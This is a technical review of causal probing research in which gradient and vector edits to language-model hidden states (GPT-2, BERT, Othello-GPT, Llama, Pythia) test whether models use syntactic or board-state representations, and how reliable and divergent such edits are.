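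My main doubt is that the probe may have learned to read GPT-2's prediction of the next word instead of a parse. In the training sentences, the correct parsing action often depends on the next word. A parser can attach a noun like "party" to its verb at once if a comma follows, but has to wait if "that" follows. GPT-2 uses the hidden state at "party" to predict that next word, so a probe could do well by reading the prediction, and an edit through the probe would then change the prediction directly, without going through a parse. The strong effect at layer 2 is evidence against this explanation, since GPT-2 has ten more layers in which to work out its prediction, but it doesn't rule it out.

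### Do the probe and the model rely on the same features?

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, object that this probe "assumes a specific mechanism unlikely to be encoded by the LM itself". They used sparse autoencoders to break the internal states of two newer models, Pythia-70m and Google's Gemma-2-2b, into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a state from a few active features, chosen from thousands. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as object nouns.

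Their test sentences included "After the politician signed the bill", which can continue with a comma if "the bill" is the object or with "was" if it is the subject. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the gap between the probabilities of the two continuations. In Pythia-70m, 65 features passed their threshold for this construction. Those in the lower layers mostly detected single words such as "the", while many in the upper layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. The list is incomplete, since the model's preference was about three and a half times as strong as normal when only these features and the lowest-layer ones, which they kept throughout, were active.

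They then switched subject features on and object features off at "bill", and moved the end of the clause from "bill" to "signed". Before the change, Pythia-70m gave the comma a higher probability than "was". Afterward, "was" had the higher probability. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on 7,952 further sentences, so it is better evidence than the GPT-2 edits that a left-to-right model uses syntax.

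A reversed preference between two possible next words can hide damage from the edit. Edits to Gemma-2-2b were meant to make the model read "the song" as the object in sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". The probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. The full stop was then more likely than "was", but more than 99% of the probability was on other words.

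Hanna and Mueller retrained the multi-layer stack probe on Pythia-70m to compare it with the model, but did not use it to edit hidden states. They traced which features drove the probe's choice between attaching the final noun to the verb and leaving it unattached, and which features drove the model's next-word prediction. They then compared equally long lists of these features layer by layer. The lists shared 60% to 80% of their features in the word embeddings and 35% to 45% in layers 3 and 4, where the syntactic features are.

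More than half of the probe's top features in layers 3 and 4 were not on the model's list, so the researchers' conclusion that the same features are responsible in both cases is only partly true. They put the overlap expected by chance near zero, but this assumes a random draw from all 32,768 features. Their method gives inactive features a score of zero, so only features active in these sentences could make either list, and two random draws from that smaller group would overlap more. If GPT-2 is similar, much of an edit through this probe changes features that matter little to the next word, which might help explain the small effects.

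They also asked Gemma-2-2b follow-up questions, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." It answered 73.0% correctly for sentences of this kind, and 70.9% and 83.3% for sentences like those about the politician and the guitarist. For the latter two kinds, the features behind its answers had almost no overlap with those that had determined the next word, and manipulating the next-word features hardly changed its accuracy on the questions. The 2021 edits to BERT had shown a similar split between predicting words and answering questions, although the 2022 dropout probes narrowed it.

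### Othello, where the right output is known

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a GPT trained on lists of moves tracks the board state. Othello's rules give the exact set of legal moves for any board, so researchers can check the model's whole output after an edit, whereas grammar in the GPT-2 experiment predicts only which continuations should become more likely.

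Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model had eight layers, with 512 numbers in each hidden state, and trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the tiles played, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves made illegal predictions in 0.02% of positions, so memorised games can't explain the result.

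Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Two-layer probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer. On an untrained network they were wrong about 26% of the time, so their accuracy on the trained model was not due to the probes' computation alone.

To change one tile, they edited the hidden state at the latest move by gradient descent on the non-linear probe's loss, and repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the top. One edit was not enough, because the states of earlier moves still encoded the old board and attention brought it back. In their example, the changed disc had returned to its old colour by the next layer, and the change lasted only after further edits. Eisape and colleagues edited only one layer at a time, so GPT-2 may have undone some of their changes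 in a similar way.

If the new board had ten legal moves, the researchers took the model's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

| Edited boards (1,000 of each) | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The impossible boards are the harder test because the model can't have been trained on them. It still predicted the moves that would be legal on them, so it must have been applying something like the rules to the edited board. Editing only the last layers was less effective. The probe's reading changed, but too few layers remained for the model to compute the new moves.

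### A different label makes the probe linear

Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the non-linearity came from how the tiles were labelled. The same network makes the moves for both players, so whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. They relabelled the tiles as "mine", "yours" and "empty", and a linear probe then beat the earlier non-linear one.

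| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Whether a linear probe works depends on the labels. Let $r$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then $c = rt$, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read $r$ directly, but no weighted sum of $r$ and $t$ gives the right sign for $c$ in all four cases. A two-layer probe can compute $c$, but it needs the extra layer to translate the model's representation into the researchers' labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe with labels like "mine" and "yours" succeeds even on a one-layer Othello model, so the simpler representation doesn't require a deep network.

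Nanda and colleagues then replaced gradient descent with a single addition at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction, multiplied by a constant, to the hidden state. They also tried erasing discs with the "empty" direction.

| Edit | Errors without an edit | Gradient edit, non-linear probe | Vector addition, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
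| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The causal result of 2022 still holds, since the gradient edits did produce the right moves, but this reanalysis overturned the claim about the form of the representation. If a property needs a non-linear probe, the model may therefore store a closely related property in a simpler form. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing what to look for.

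The warning applies to syntax as well. In BERT, edits through multi-layer distance probes worked better than edits through linear ones, and in GPT-2 the multi-layer stack probe succeeded where the geometric probe failed. Both models may store syntax non-linearly, or the probes' extra layers may be converting features the models store linearly into the labels that researchers chose. Tree distances and parser actions are linguists' labels, just as black and white were the Othello researchers' labels. GEN is a plausible example of a mismatch, because it combines "this noun is a subject" with "this noun phrase isn't finished", which would be useful for a language model to represent separately. It makes sense to try other labels before concluding that a representation is non-linear, though the right ones are harder to find for syntax than for Othello, where the rules of the game suggested them.

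Non-linear probes also make edits harder to predict. With $c = rt$, an edit can change the colour the probe reads by changing either $r$, the owner of the disc, or $t$, whose turn it is. Changing $t$ would disrupt the model's predictions of legal moves across the whole board. The low error rates show that this rarely happened in Othello, but we can't check a language model's output as completely.

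An edit can work almost perfectly even if the model also relies on other representations. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues could often read all the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Their edits still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. They suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves, including simpler ones that don't need the whole board.

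### Tests on newer language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a probe's gradient to edit a parse in a language model much larger than GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) comes close, since it studies edits that change a linguistic property in a hidden state and measures their effect on the next word. However, its example is the number of a noun, as in the 2018 work, not a whole parse.

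*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a negative result for Qwen3-0.6B, a newer but smaller model than GPT-2 XL. The researchers tried adding a linear probe's weights to the hidden states, which moves a state in the same direction as a gradient edit through that probe. They also tried the difference between the average states of the two classes. Neither edit affected the model's choices at any strength tested. However, the base version of the model got only 48% to 55% of the choices right, which is about chance. If the version that was edited performed similarly, it may not have been using the syntactic information, and the result is weak evidence about models that can do the task.

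Repeating the parse edits on a large model would also require a good probe for that model. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that structural probes are biased by how close together words are in the sentence and represent deep structure poorly. An edit using such a probe could move two words' hidden states closer together because the probe confuses closeness in the sentence with a link in the parse tree.

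## 2023 to 2026: measuring what a gradient edit changes

The 2021 and 2022 edits to BERT had no limit on how far they could move a hidden state, and Tucker and colleagues checked them with the same probes that had guided them. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) limited how far each value in the state could move. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used separate probes to measure whether an edit changed the intended property and left another unchanged. They found that gradient edits in BERT's final layer usually changed whether a verb's subject was encoded as singular or plural, but also disturbed the encoding of a nearby noun's number.

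### Keeping the edit inside a box

Davies and colleagues borrowed their method from adversarial attacks, which use gradients to find small changes to an input that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Here the classifier is the probe $g$, and its input is the hidden state $h$. The attack looks for a state $h'$ that the probe reads as the target value $z'$, while no coordinate moves by more than $\epsilon$:

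$$\max_i |h'_i - h_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The new state therefore has to stay inside a box centred on the old one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$h' = h - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_h L(g(h), z')\big).$$

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so a coordinate that barely affects the probe moves as far as one that affects it strongly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

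$$h^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(h^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_h L(g(h^t), z')\big)\Big).$$

The operation $\Pi$ moves any coordinate outside the box to the nearest edge. Davies and colleagues used 40 steps with $\alpha = \epsilon/10$. A coordinate can reach the edge in ten steps, which leaves thirty in which it can move back if the gradient changes sign.

Both updates have a minus sign because they lower the loss on the new label. An update can instead use a plus sign and raise the loss on the old label. For a two-way probe, this gives the same step. With three or more values the steps can differ, because moving away from the old value doesn't determine which new value the state approaches. Davies and colleagues' printed formula for FGSM combines a plus sign with the new label, which would push the state the wrong way. This is probably a misprint, since their text says the step minimises the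 loss.

FGSM limits how far each coordinate moves, but its sign function can also change information in the state that the probe doesn't use. In the two-number example from the LSTM experiment, the probe's weights are $(2,-1)$ and the state is $(0.2, 0.6)$, which gives a score of $-0.2$, or "singular". With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM moves the state to $(0.3, 0.5)$, so the score rises to $0.1$ and the prediction changes to "plural". But the state's dot product with the perpendicular direction $(1,2)$ falls from 1.4 to 1.3, whereas the plain gradient step left it unchanged. Moving by $(0.12, -0.06)$ would raise the score by the same amount and keep that dot product at 1.4, but 0.12 exceeds the limit of 0.1 per coordinate.

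Davies and colleagues describe the 2021 method as an unconstrained attack and warn that it can damage the state indiscriminately. A bounded attack, which confines the edited state to a box around the original, can fail because the box may contain no state that the probe classifies as the target value. Such a failure is informative because it means a small edit can't change the probe's output.

### Edits to word relations in BERT and RoBERTa

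Davies and colleagues tried bounded edits on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model with a different training procedure. The prompts tested 14 relations of meaning between words, not syntax, and each relation had its own set of prompts. In "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", for example, the answer "device" names the kind of thing a laser is. The researchers trained a probe for each relation and used FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ to edit the blank's final-layer state until the relation seemed absent.

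If a model uses only the right relation, removing that relation should replace all its top predictions, and removing any of the other 13 should replace none. Davies and colleagues scored how closely each model matched this ideal. BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, although their accuracy on the prompts was almost equal (31.0% and 30.9%). A model whose predictions changed completely after every edit would score 1/14, or 0.071. They conclude that the models rely partly on the right relation and partly on irrelevant associations.

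This baseline is too easy to beat. A model whose predictions never changed would score 13/14, or 0.929, without using any of the relations. We can also calculate from BERT's score that edits to the 13 irrelevant relations replaced between 59% and 67% of its top predictions on average. BERT may use these relations when it shouldn't, or the edits may have damaged its final state. The researchers chose 0.1 because larger edits did too much damage, and even random changes of 0.3 caused a lot of damage. They report no score for random changes of 0.1, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

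### Checking the edit with another probe

Canby and colleagues checked their edits with validation probes, which were not used to make the edits, because an edit is designed to change the output of the probe that guides it. One validation probe gives a probability for each possible value of the target property, and another does the same for a property that should stay unchanged.

Completeness is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value after the edit. (The general definition is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output and the desired output, which comes to the same thing here.) Selectivity measures how little the other property changed:

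$$S = 1 - \frac{d(Q_{\text{after}}, Q_{\text{before}})}{m}.$$

$Q$ is the validation probe's output for the other property. The distance $d$ is half the sum of the changes in its probabilities, and $m$ is the largest distance possible from the starting point, so $S$ always lies between 0 and 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Take the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where an edit should change the subject's number from singular to plural and leave the number of "keys" alone. Suppose the probability of a plural subject rises from 0.02 to 0.90, while the probability that the nearby noun is plural falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Completeness is 0.90. The distance for the nearby noun is 0.30 and $m$ is 0.80, so selectivity is $1 - 0.30/0.80 = 0.625$. Reliability is then

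$$R = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.625}{0.90 + 0.625} = 0.74.$$

A stronger edit might raise the first probability to 0.99 but lower the second to 0.10, which would reduce selectivity to 0.125 and reliability to 0.22. With no edit, selectivity would be 1, but completeness would be 0.02 and reliability 0.04. The harmonic mean is the better choice because an ordinary average would give a score of 0.51 for making no edit.

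### Subject number in BERT

Canby and colleagues took their sentences from the Wikipedia agreement data that Linzen and colleagues collected in 2016. They trained validation probes on 40% of the sentences and the probes that guide the edits on another 40%, then tested on the remaining 20%, about 305,000 sentences. All the probes read BERT's state at the blank where the verb should be. The target property was the subject's number, and the other property was the number of a noun that stands just before the verb but isn't its subject. Only about 50,000 test sentences contain such a noun, so selectivity can be measured only on those.

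In ordinary text, the grammatical number of a subject is correlated with that of a nearby noun. In the test set, the nearby noun is plural after roughly 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones. A probe for the subject's number can therefore do slightly better by also using the nearby noun's number. The researchers trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the training data for the probes that guide the edits, because researchers can't always remove such correlations in practice.

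The experiments used 29 values of $\epsilon$ between 0.005 and 5.0 and three gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They compared these attacks with AlterRep, the linear sign-flipping method from the relative-clause experiment, and with two methods that remove grammatical number instead of changing it. The table gives each method's final-layer scores at the strength where it was most reliable.

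| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient, non-linear probe | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| PGD | gradient, non-linear probe | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| AutoAttack | gradient, non-linear probe | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| AlterRep | linear change of value | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

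All three gradient attacks changed the subject's number fairly well, but they also moved the validation probe's output for the other noun by about 60% of the largest possible amount. Correlated training data can't fully explain this, because AlterRep used the same data and was much more selective. The two removal methods may do badly partly because every subject in an English sentence has number, so no natural hidden state matches the result they are meant to produce.

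All three gradient attacks were more reliable than the other methods in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12. FGSM and PGD had the highest scores overall, in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number non-linearly in its early and middle layers and more linearly towards the end, where a linear function has to turn the state into word scores. The Othello results are a reason for caution about this explanation, since a different choice of labels made an apparently non-linear representation linear.

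Canby and colleagues later extended their tests to GPT-2 and three Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. In the version published in December 2025 under the same title, they conclude that non-linear edits are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions" (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2025). AlterRep's advantage in late layers therefore seems less general than the first results on BERT suggested. Every method still lost selectivity as it became more complete, so that trade-off held up better.

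### Large effects and side effects

A reliable edit should be better evidence about the model than an unreliable one, so Canby and colleagues also measured how the edits changed BERT's choice of verb form. Without an edit, BERT chose the correct form in 98.62% of sentences. With AlterRep, it chose the wrong form almost every time at most of the strengths they tried. Gradient attacks had the same effect only when $\epsilon$ was above the value that made them most reliable. At those larger values, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower.

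This is a problem for anyone who judges an edit by its effect on the output. Tucker and colleagues preferred the probes whose edits shifted BERT's predictions most clearly in the expected direction. If BERT reacts the same way to gradient edits in general, the edit strength with the largest effect may also have the most side effects. It would be better to choose the strength by its reliability before looking at the output.

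The side effect in this test probably didn't cause the wrong verbs by itself, because the nearby noun's number shouldn't determine the verb. But BERT's choice of verb could depend partly on that number, as the LSTM's did when it made agreement errors. One could check this by deliberately editing the nearby noun's number and measuring how often the verb changes.

The researchers also didn't measure the edits' effect in the same place that the edits are reliable. The accuracy figures come only from the final layer, after which only the word-prediction step remains. As with the parse probe for GPT-2, a probe at the blank could just be detecting the word that BERT is about to predict, since the correct verb form always matches the subject's number. Editing layer 4 would be a better test because the later layers would still have to use the changed number.

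### Blind spots of validation probes

Validation probes are trained on different sentences than the probes they check, but they read the same states and are trained on the same labels, so they can make the same mistakes. If the state holds two copies of a property and both probes read the copy the model doesn't use, the validation probe will indicate that the edit was complete even though the copy the model uses hasn't changed.

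Using several kinds of validation probe would reduce this risk. Canby and colleagues found the same main trends with linear and non-linear probes. This rules out a result that depends on one type of probe, but both types might still rely on the same copy of the information. Training validation probes with dropout, or on separate parts of the state, would check for redundancy more directly. Validation probes are also not trained on edited states, so their readings are less certain on states unlike those that real text produces.

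Selectivity covers only the properties that researchers measure, which in this case was one noun's number. An edit could score 1 and still change the verb's tense or the model's prediction of the next word. The validation probe for the nearby noun was also fairly weak. It was 88.4% accurate in the final layer, but always guessing "singular" would be about 81.5% accurate. Some of the change in the probe's output may therefore be noise, and the probe may also miss real changes.

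Even so, such a check could help settle whether the 2021 coordination edits also made the blank more plural. A validation probe for verb number, trained on sentences where number and attachment are independent, could measure this directly. Davies and colleagues also suggest adding a penalty to the edit's loss when the edit changes another probe's reading, but leave this for future work.

### An edit without a probe

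In May 2026, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* compared FGSM, PGD and AlterRep with a gradient edit that needs no probe. The researchers argue that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the way the model uses grammatical number, so they follow the gradient of the model's own output. To change "is" to "are", their method raises the margin, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is" before the model converts scores into probabilities.

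By default they edit the final layer, where the calculation is simple. Each word $v$ has a weight vector $w_v$, and its score is $w_v \cdot h$ plus a constant. The gradient of the margin is therefore $d = w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}$, whatever the sentence. After $K$ steps of size $\alpha$, the state and the change in margin are

$$h' = h + K\alpha\, d, \qquad \text{margin}' - \text{margin} = K\alpha\,|d|^2.$$

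If $|d|^2 = 25$, ten steps of size 0.02 raise the margin by 5, which multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by $e^5$, or about 148. Odds of 20 to 1 in favor of "is" would become about 7 to 1 in favor of "are".

The researchers tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and the much smaller Pythia-70m. They used the same measures and source of Wikipedia sentences as Canby and colleagues.

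| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 |
| | PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 |
| | AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 |
| | margin edit, no probe | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 |
| Pythia-70m | FGSM | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| | PGD | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |
| | AlterRep | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| | margin edit, no probe | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |

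The margin edit was the most reliable method on both models. On Llama, FGSM often failed to change the subject's number and still disturbed the other noun. On Pythia-70m it had almost no side effects, mostly because it changed too little. The table above uses the main results. An appendix gives PGD exactly the same scores on Pythia-70m as on Llama, probably because of a copying error.

Part of the margin edit's success came from lowering the old word's score. When the researchers only raised the new word's score, completeness on Llama fell from 0.941 to 0.741, while selectivity hardly changed.

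The ranking of the methods varied more on CausalGym, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect. In one set with prepositional phrases between subject and verb, PGD's reliability was 0.365 on Llama and 0.922 on Pythia-70m. In a set where a word such as "who" is linked to a missing subject, FGSM scored 0.958 on Llama and the margin edit scored 0.635, but on Pythia-70m FGSM scored 0.511 and the margin edit scored 1. The researchers say the gradient attacks depend on probe quality, and some probes were only about 70% accurate on Pythia-70m.

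Many of the CausalGym selectivity scores are exactly 1 for every method, which is suspicious. The edits were supposed to preserve the type of the last preposition before the verb. If a set of sentences contains no preposition, or always the same type, a validation probe can learn to give the same answer for every hidden state. Selectivity would then be 1 even if the edit had damaged everything else.

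### Can the margin edit show what a model uses?

The change in the verb is not evidence that the model uses a representation of grammatical number to choose verbs, because the method makes that change directly. With enough steps, the same formula would also make the model prefer "banana" to "is", although the two words have no grammatical relation.

A probe-guided edit changes the property and then tests the output. The margin edit changes the output and then tests the property, by measuring how much the validation probe's prediction of the subject's number changes. On Llama, completeness was 0.941, so a direction computed only from two verbs also changed the number the probe predicted for the subject. The model may store the subject's number and the verb choice together, or a final-layer probe for the subject's number may actually be detecting the upcoming verb.

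Margin edits could provide evidence that the model uses what they change if researchers made them before the final layer and measured outputs that the edit did not optimise. After an edit that favours "are" over "is", for instance, they could test whether the model also prefers "have" to "has", or refers to the subject as "they" in the next sentence. If the edit were made in the final layer, a preference for "have" would mostly show that the weight vectors of plural verbs resemble one another. After an edit in an earlier layer, passing these tests would mean that the later layers treat the changed direction as grammatical number in general.

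One of the paper's examples shows why such a test needs care. The researchers used a version of their method that looks several words ahead to change "his" to "her" in "the boy with the red shirt took his own bag". The model kept "the boy" but began the next sentence with "She". The researchers take this as a sign that the edit had completely changed the gender in the hidden state. But "her" was already in the text by then, and the model could have produced "She" from that word alone.

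## Whether the edit misleads the model instead of informing it, 2021 to 2026

Gradient edits use the same method as adversarial attacks, so an edit might exploit a quirk of the probe and put the model into a state that no sentence produces. Tucker and colleagues replied in 2021 that they were choosing between valid parses and looking for changes in BERT's output that follow grammar. This addresses general damage to the state fairly well. But *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network, built for the paper, in which an unnatural state produces the expected output by a route that real inputs never use. The studies of parse edits do not report how far their edited states were from real ones.

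### The objection

An adversarial image looks like the original photograph to people, but slight changes to its pixels make a network give it the wrong label. A gradient edit may fool a probe in the same way.

Such attacks are easy because hidden states have many coordinates. Suppose a linear probe has 1,024 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and gives a state a score of −2.56, which corresponds to a 7% probability of "plural". Moving every coordinate by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $1{,}024 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 5.12$, and the probability becomes 93%. If the coordinates are typically about 1 in size, the edit moves the state by only 5% of its length.

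We have little reason to trust the probe's output on the edited state. The probe was trained on states that the model computed from real sentences, and this training did not constrain its output on other states.

The objection applies to both negative and positive results. If the change doesn't affect the later layers, the output stays the same, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use syntax. If it does affect them, they are processing a kind of state that never occurred in training, so their response may not show how they process real sentences.

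### The reply of 2021

The objection that an edit misleads the model dates back to the original parse edits. Tucker and colleagues thank their reviewers for comments on adversarial attacks, and reply that an attack on an image aims for a wrong label, whereas both parses of their test sentences are valid. They add that they were looking for states that change the outputs of both the probe and the model. They also argue that a state that changes only the probe's output is still informative, because it shows that the probe and the model rely on different features.

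The point about valid parses is weak, because the edited states may match a valid parse and still resemble nothing that BERT ever computes. English allows two readings of "the girl saw the boy with the telescope", but BERT computes only one set of hidden states for it. The last argument has a similar problem, because if the edit exploited a quirk of the probe, the mismatch shows how the probe behaves on unnatural states and not what the model does with real ones.

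The better argument is that the model's output has to move in the direction grammar predicts. This rules out some rival explanations more fully than others.

| Rival explanation | What edits towards the two parses would do | Does a predicted shift exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The edit fools only the probe | Leave the output unchanged | Yes |
| The edit damages the state in general | Change the output in similar ways | Mostly, if the two edits are of similar size |
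| The edit happens to favour one kind of word | Produce a difference in either direction | Partly |
| The edit changes something correlated with the parse | Produce the predicted difference | No |
| The unnatural state triggers a route that real sentences don't use | Produce the predicted difference, in some cases | No |

An accidental preference for one kind of word is hard to exclude using the coordination sentences. The difference between the two edits can favour only plural or singular words, so an accident would match the prediction half the time, and it would affect all 243 near-identical sentences in the same way. Testing two constructions reduces the chance of a lucky match to one in four. The 2022 edits also shifted answers to questions, so coincidence is a poor explanation for all the results together. The edits could still work by changing a correlated property or by a route the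 model does not normally use, and more sentences of the same kind would not help to exclude either possibility.

### States that no sentence produces

Grant and colleagues call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that the model computes from real inputs. In the earlier example of redundant encoding, the two numbers always agree, so the only real states are $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. An edit through a probe that reads only the second number moves $(-1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$, which is divergent because the two numbers disagree. Limiting the size of the edit, as Davies and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because a box around $(-1,-1)$ large enough to contain $(1,1)$ also contains $(-1,1)$.

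Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates between real states always produces real states only if the coordinates' values can occur in every combination. If the set of real states is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members, it meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Swaps within a circle of radius $r$, for example, can produce a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The proof doesn't cover gradient steps, but they can fail for the same reason, by changing some values without changing correlated ones.

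The researchers then measured divergence for three common interventions on language models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the average difference between two classes to a hidden state, and separately replaced hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new coordinates for the hidden state and swaps some of them between inputs.

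Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that one set of points has to move to become another. For $N$ real states $h_i$ and $N$ edited states $\hat h_i$, it amounts to

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h_i-\hat h_{\pi(i)}\rVert,$$

where $\pi$ pairs each real state with one edited state. Two samples of real states also differ somewhat, so the researchers used the distance between real states as a baseline. All three interventions exceeded it. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't invalidate an intervention or the conclusions drawn from it.

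None of these experiments tested a gradient edit on a probe's loss. The closest method they tested was adding an average difference, which moves every state in the same direction, as a gradient step through a linear probe does. The 2021 edits ran for thousands of steps with no limit on how far they could move a state, so we expect them to diverge too, but we don't know how far.

### When an unnatural state does harm

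Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result unchanged, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. More generally, a change that never alters the later network's output doesn't undermine a claim about that network as a whole, but it can still mislead someone who wants to know what happens at each step inside.

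A large change can also be harmless. If the later layers use only the sign of a value, moving it from 1 to 1.33, as a dropout probe can do in the two-number example, may create an unnatural state without changing the output.

For a harmful case, Grant and colleagues constructed a circuit in which a state of four numbers feeds three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\\
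u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network outputs "A" if the sum of its units is positive and "B" if it is zero. Real inputs produce only four states, two for each class. The average A state minus the average B state is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this difference to a B state should change the output to "A".

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
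|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Real A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Real B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Real B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works entirely through $u_3$, which is zero for every real input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. Someone who saw only the answers would wrongly count the first edit as evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

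We can try a gradient edit on the same circuit, using a probe that adds $h_1$ and $h_2$. The sum is exactly 1 for both A states and 0 for both B states. Starting from the first B state, gradient descent on the squared error raises the two numbers equally and ends at $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. All three units are still zero, so the network answers "B". This is a false negative, because the network does use $h_1$ and $h_2$ to recognise A. If the edit goes slightly further, to $(0.6, 0.6, 1, 0)$, the units become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The answer is now "A", but this positive is partly misleading because half of the score comes from the hidden pathway.

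An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a third answer, "C", and a number from the context. After the first edit in the table, the network still answers "A" if the context number is below 0.75, but answers "C" if it is higher. Without the edit, the same arithmetic gives "C" only above 1.25. An edit can therefore look successful in one set of sentences and disrupt another. The 2021 masked-word tests were poorly suited to finding such effects because they used two sentence patterns and measured probabilities only within a short list of words.

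### Pulling edited states towards real ones

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a second loss when training DAS. It is lower when the edited state $\hat h$ is close to $\bar h$, a real state (or an average of several) with the values that the edit should produce:

$$L_{\text{real}} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h-\bar h\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h,\bar h).$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence while the swaps stayed as successful as before. In an artificial task with ten classes, the researchers applied the loss only to the coordinates DAS had identified as relevant. The earth mover's distance along the two meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, with success rates of 99.7% and 99.9%.

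The new loss also helped when the researchers trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in success on the other group. But the runs included three kinds of training loss, so part of the correlation may reflect other differences between the losses.

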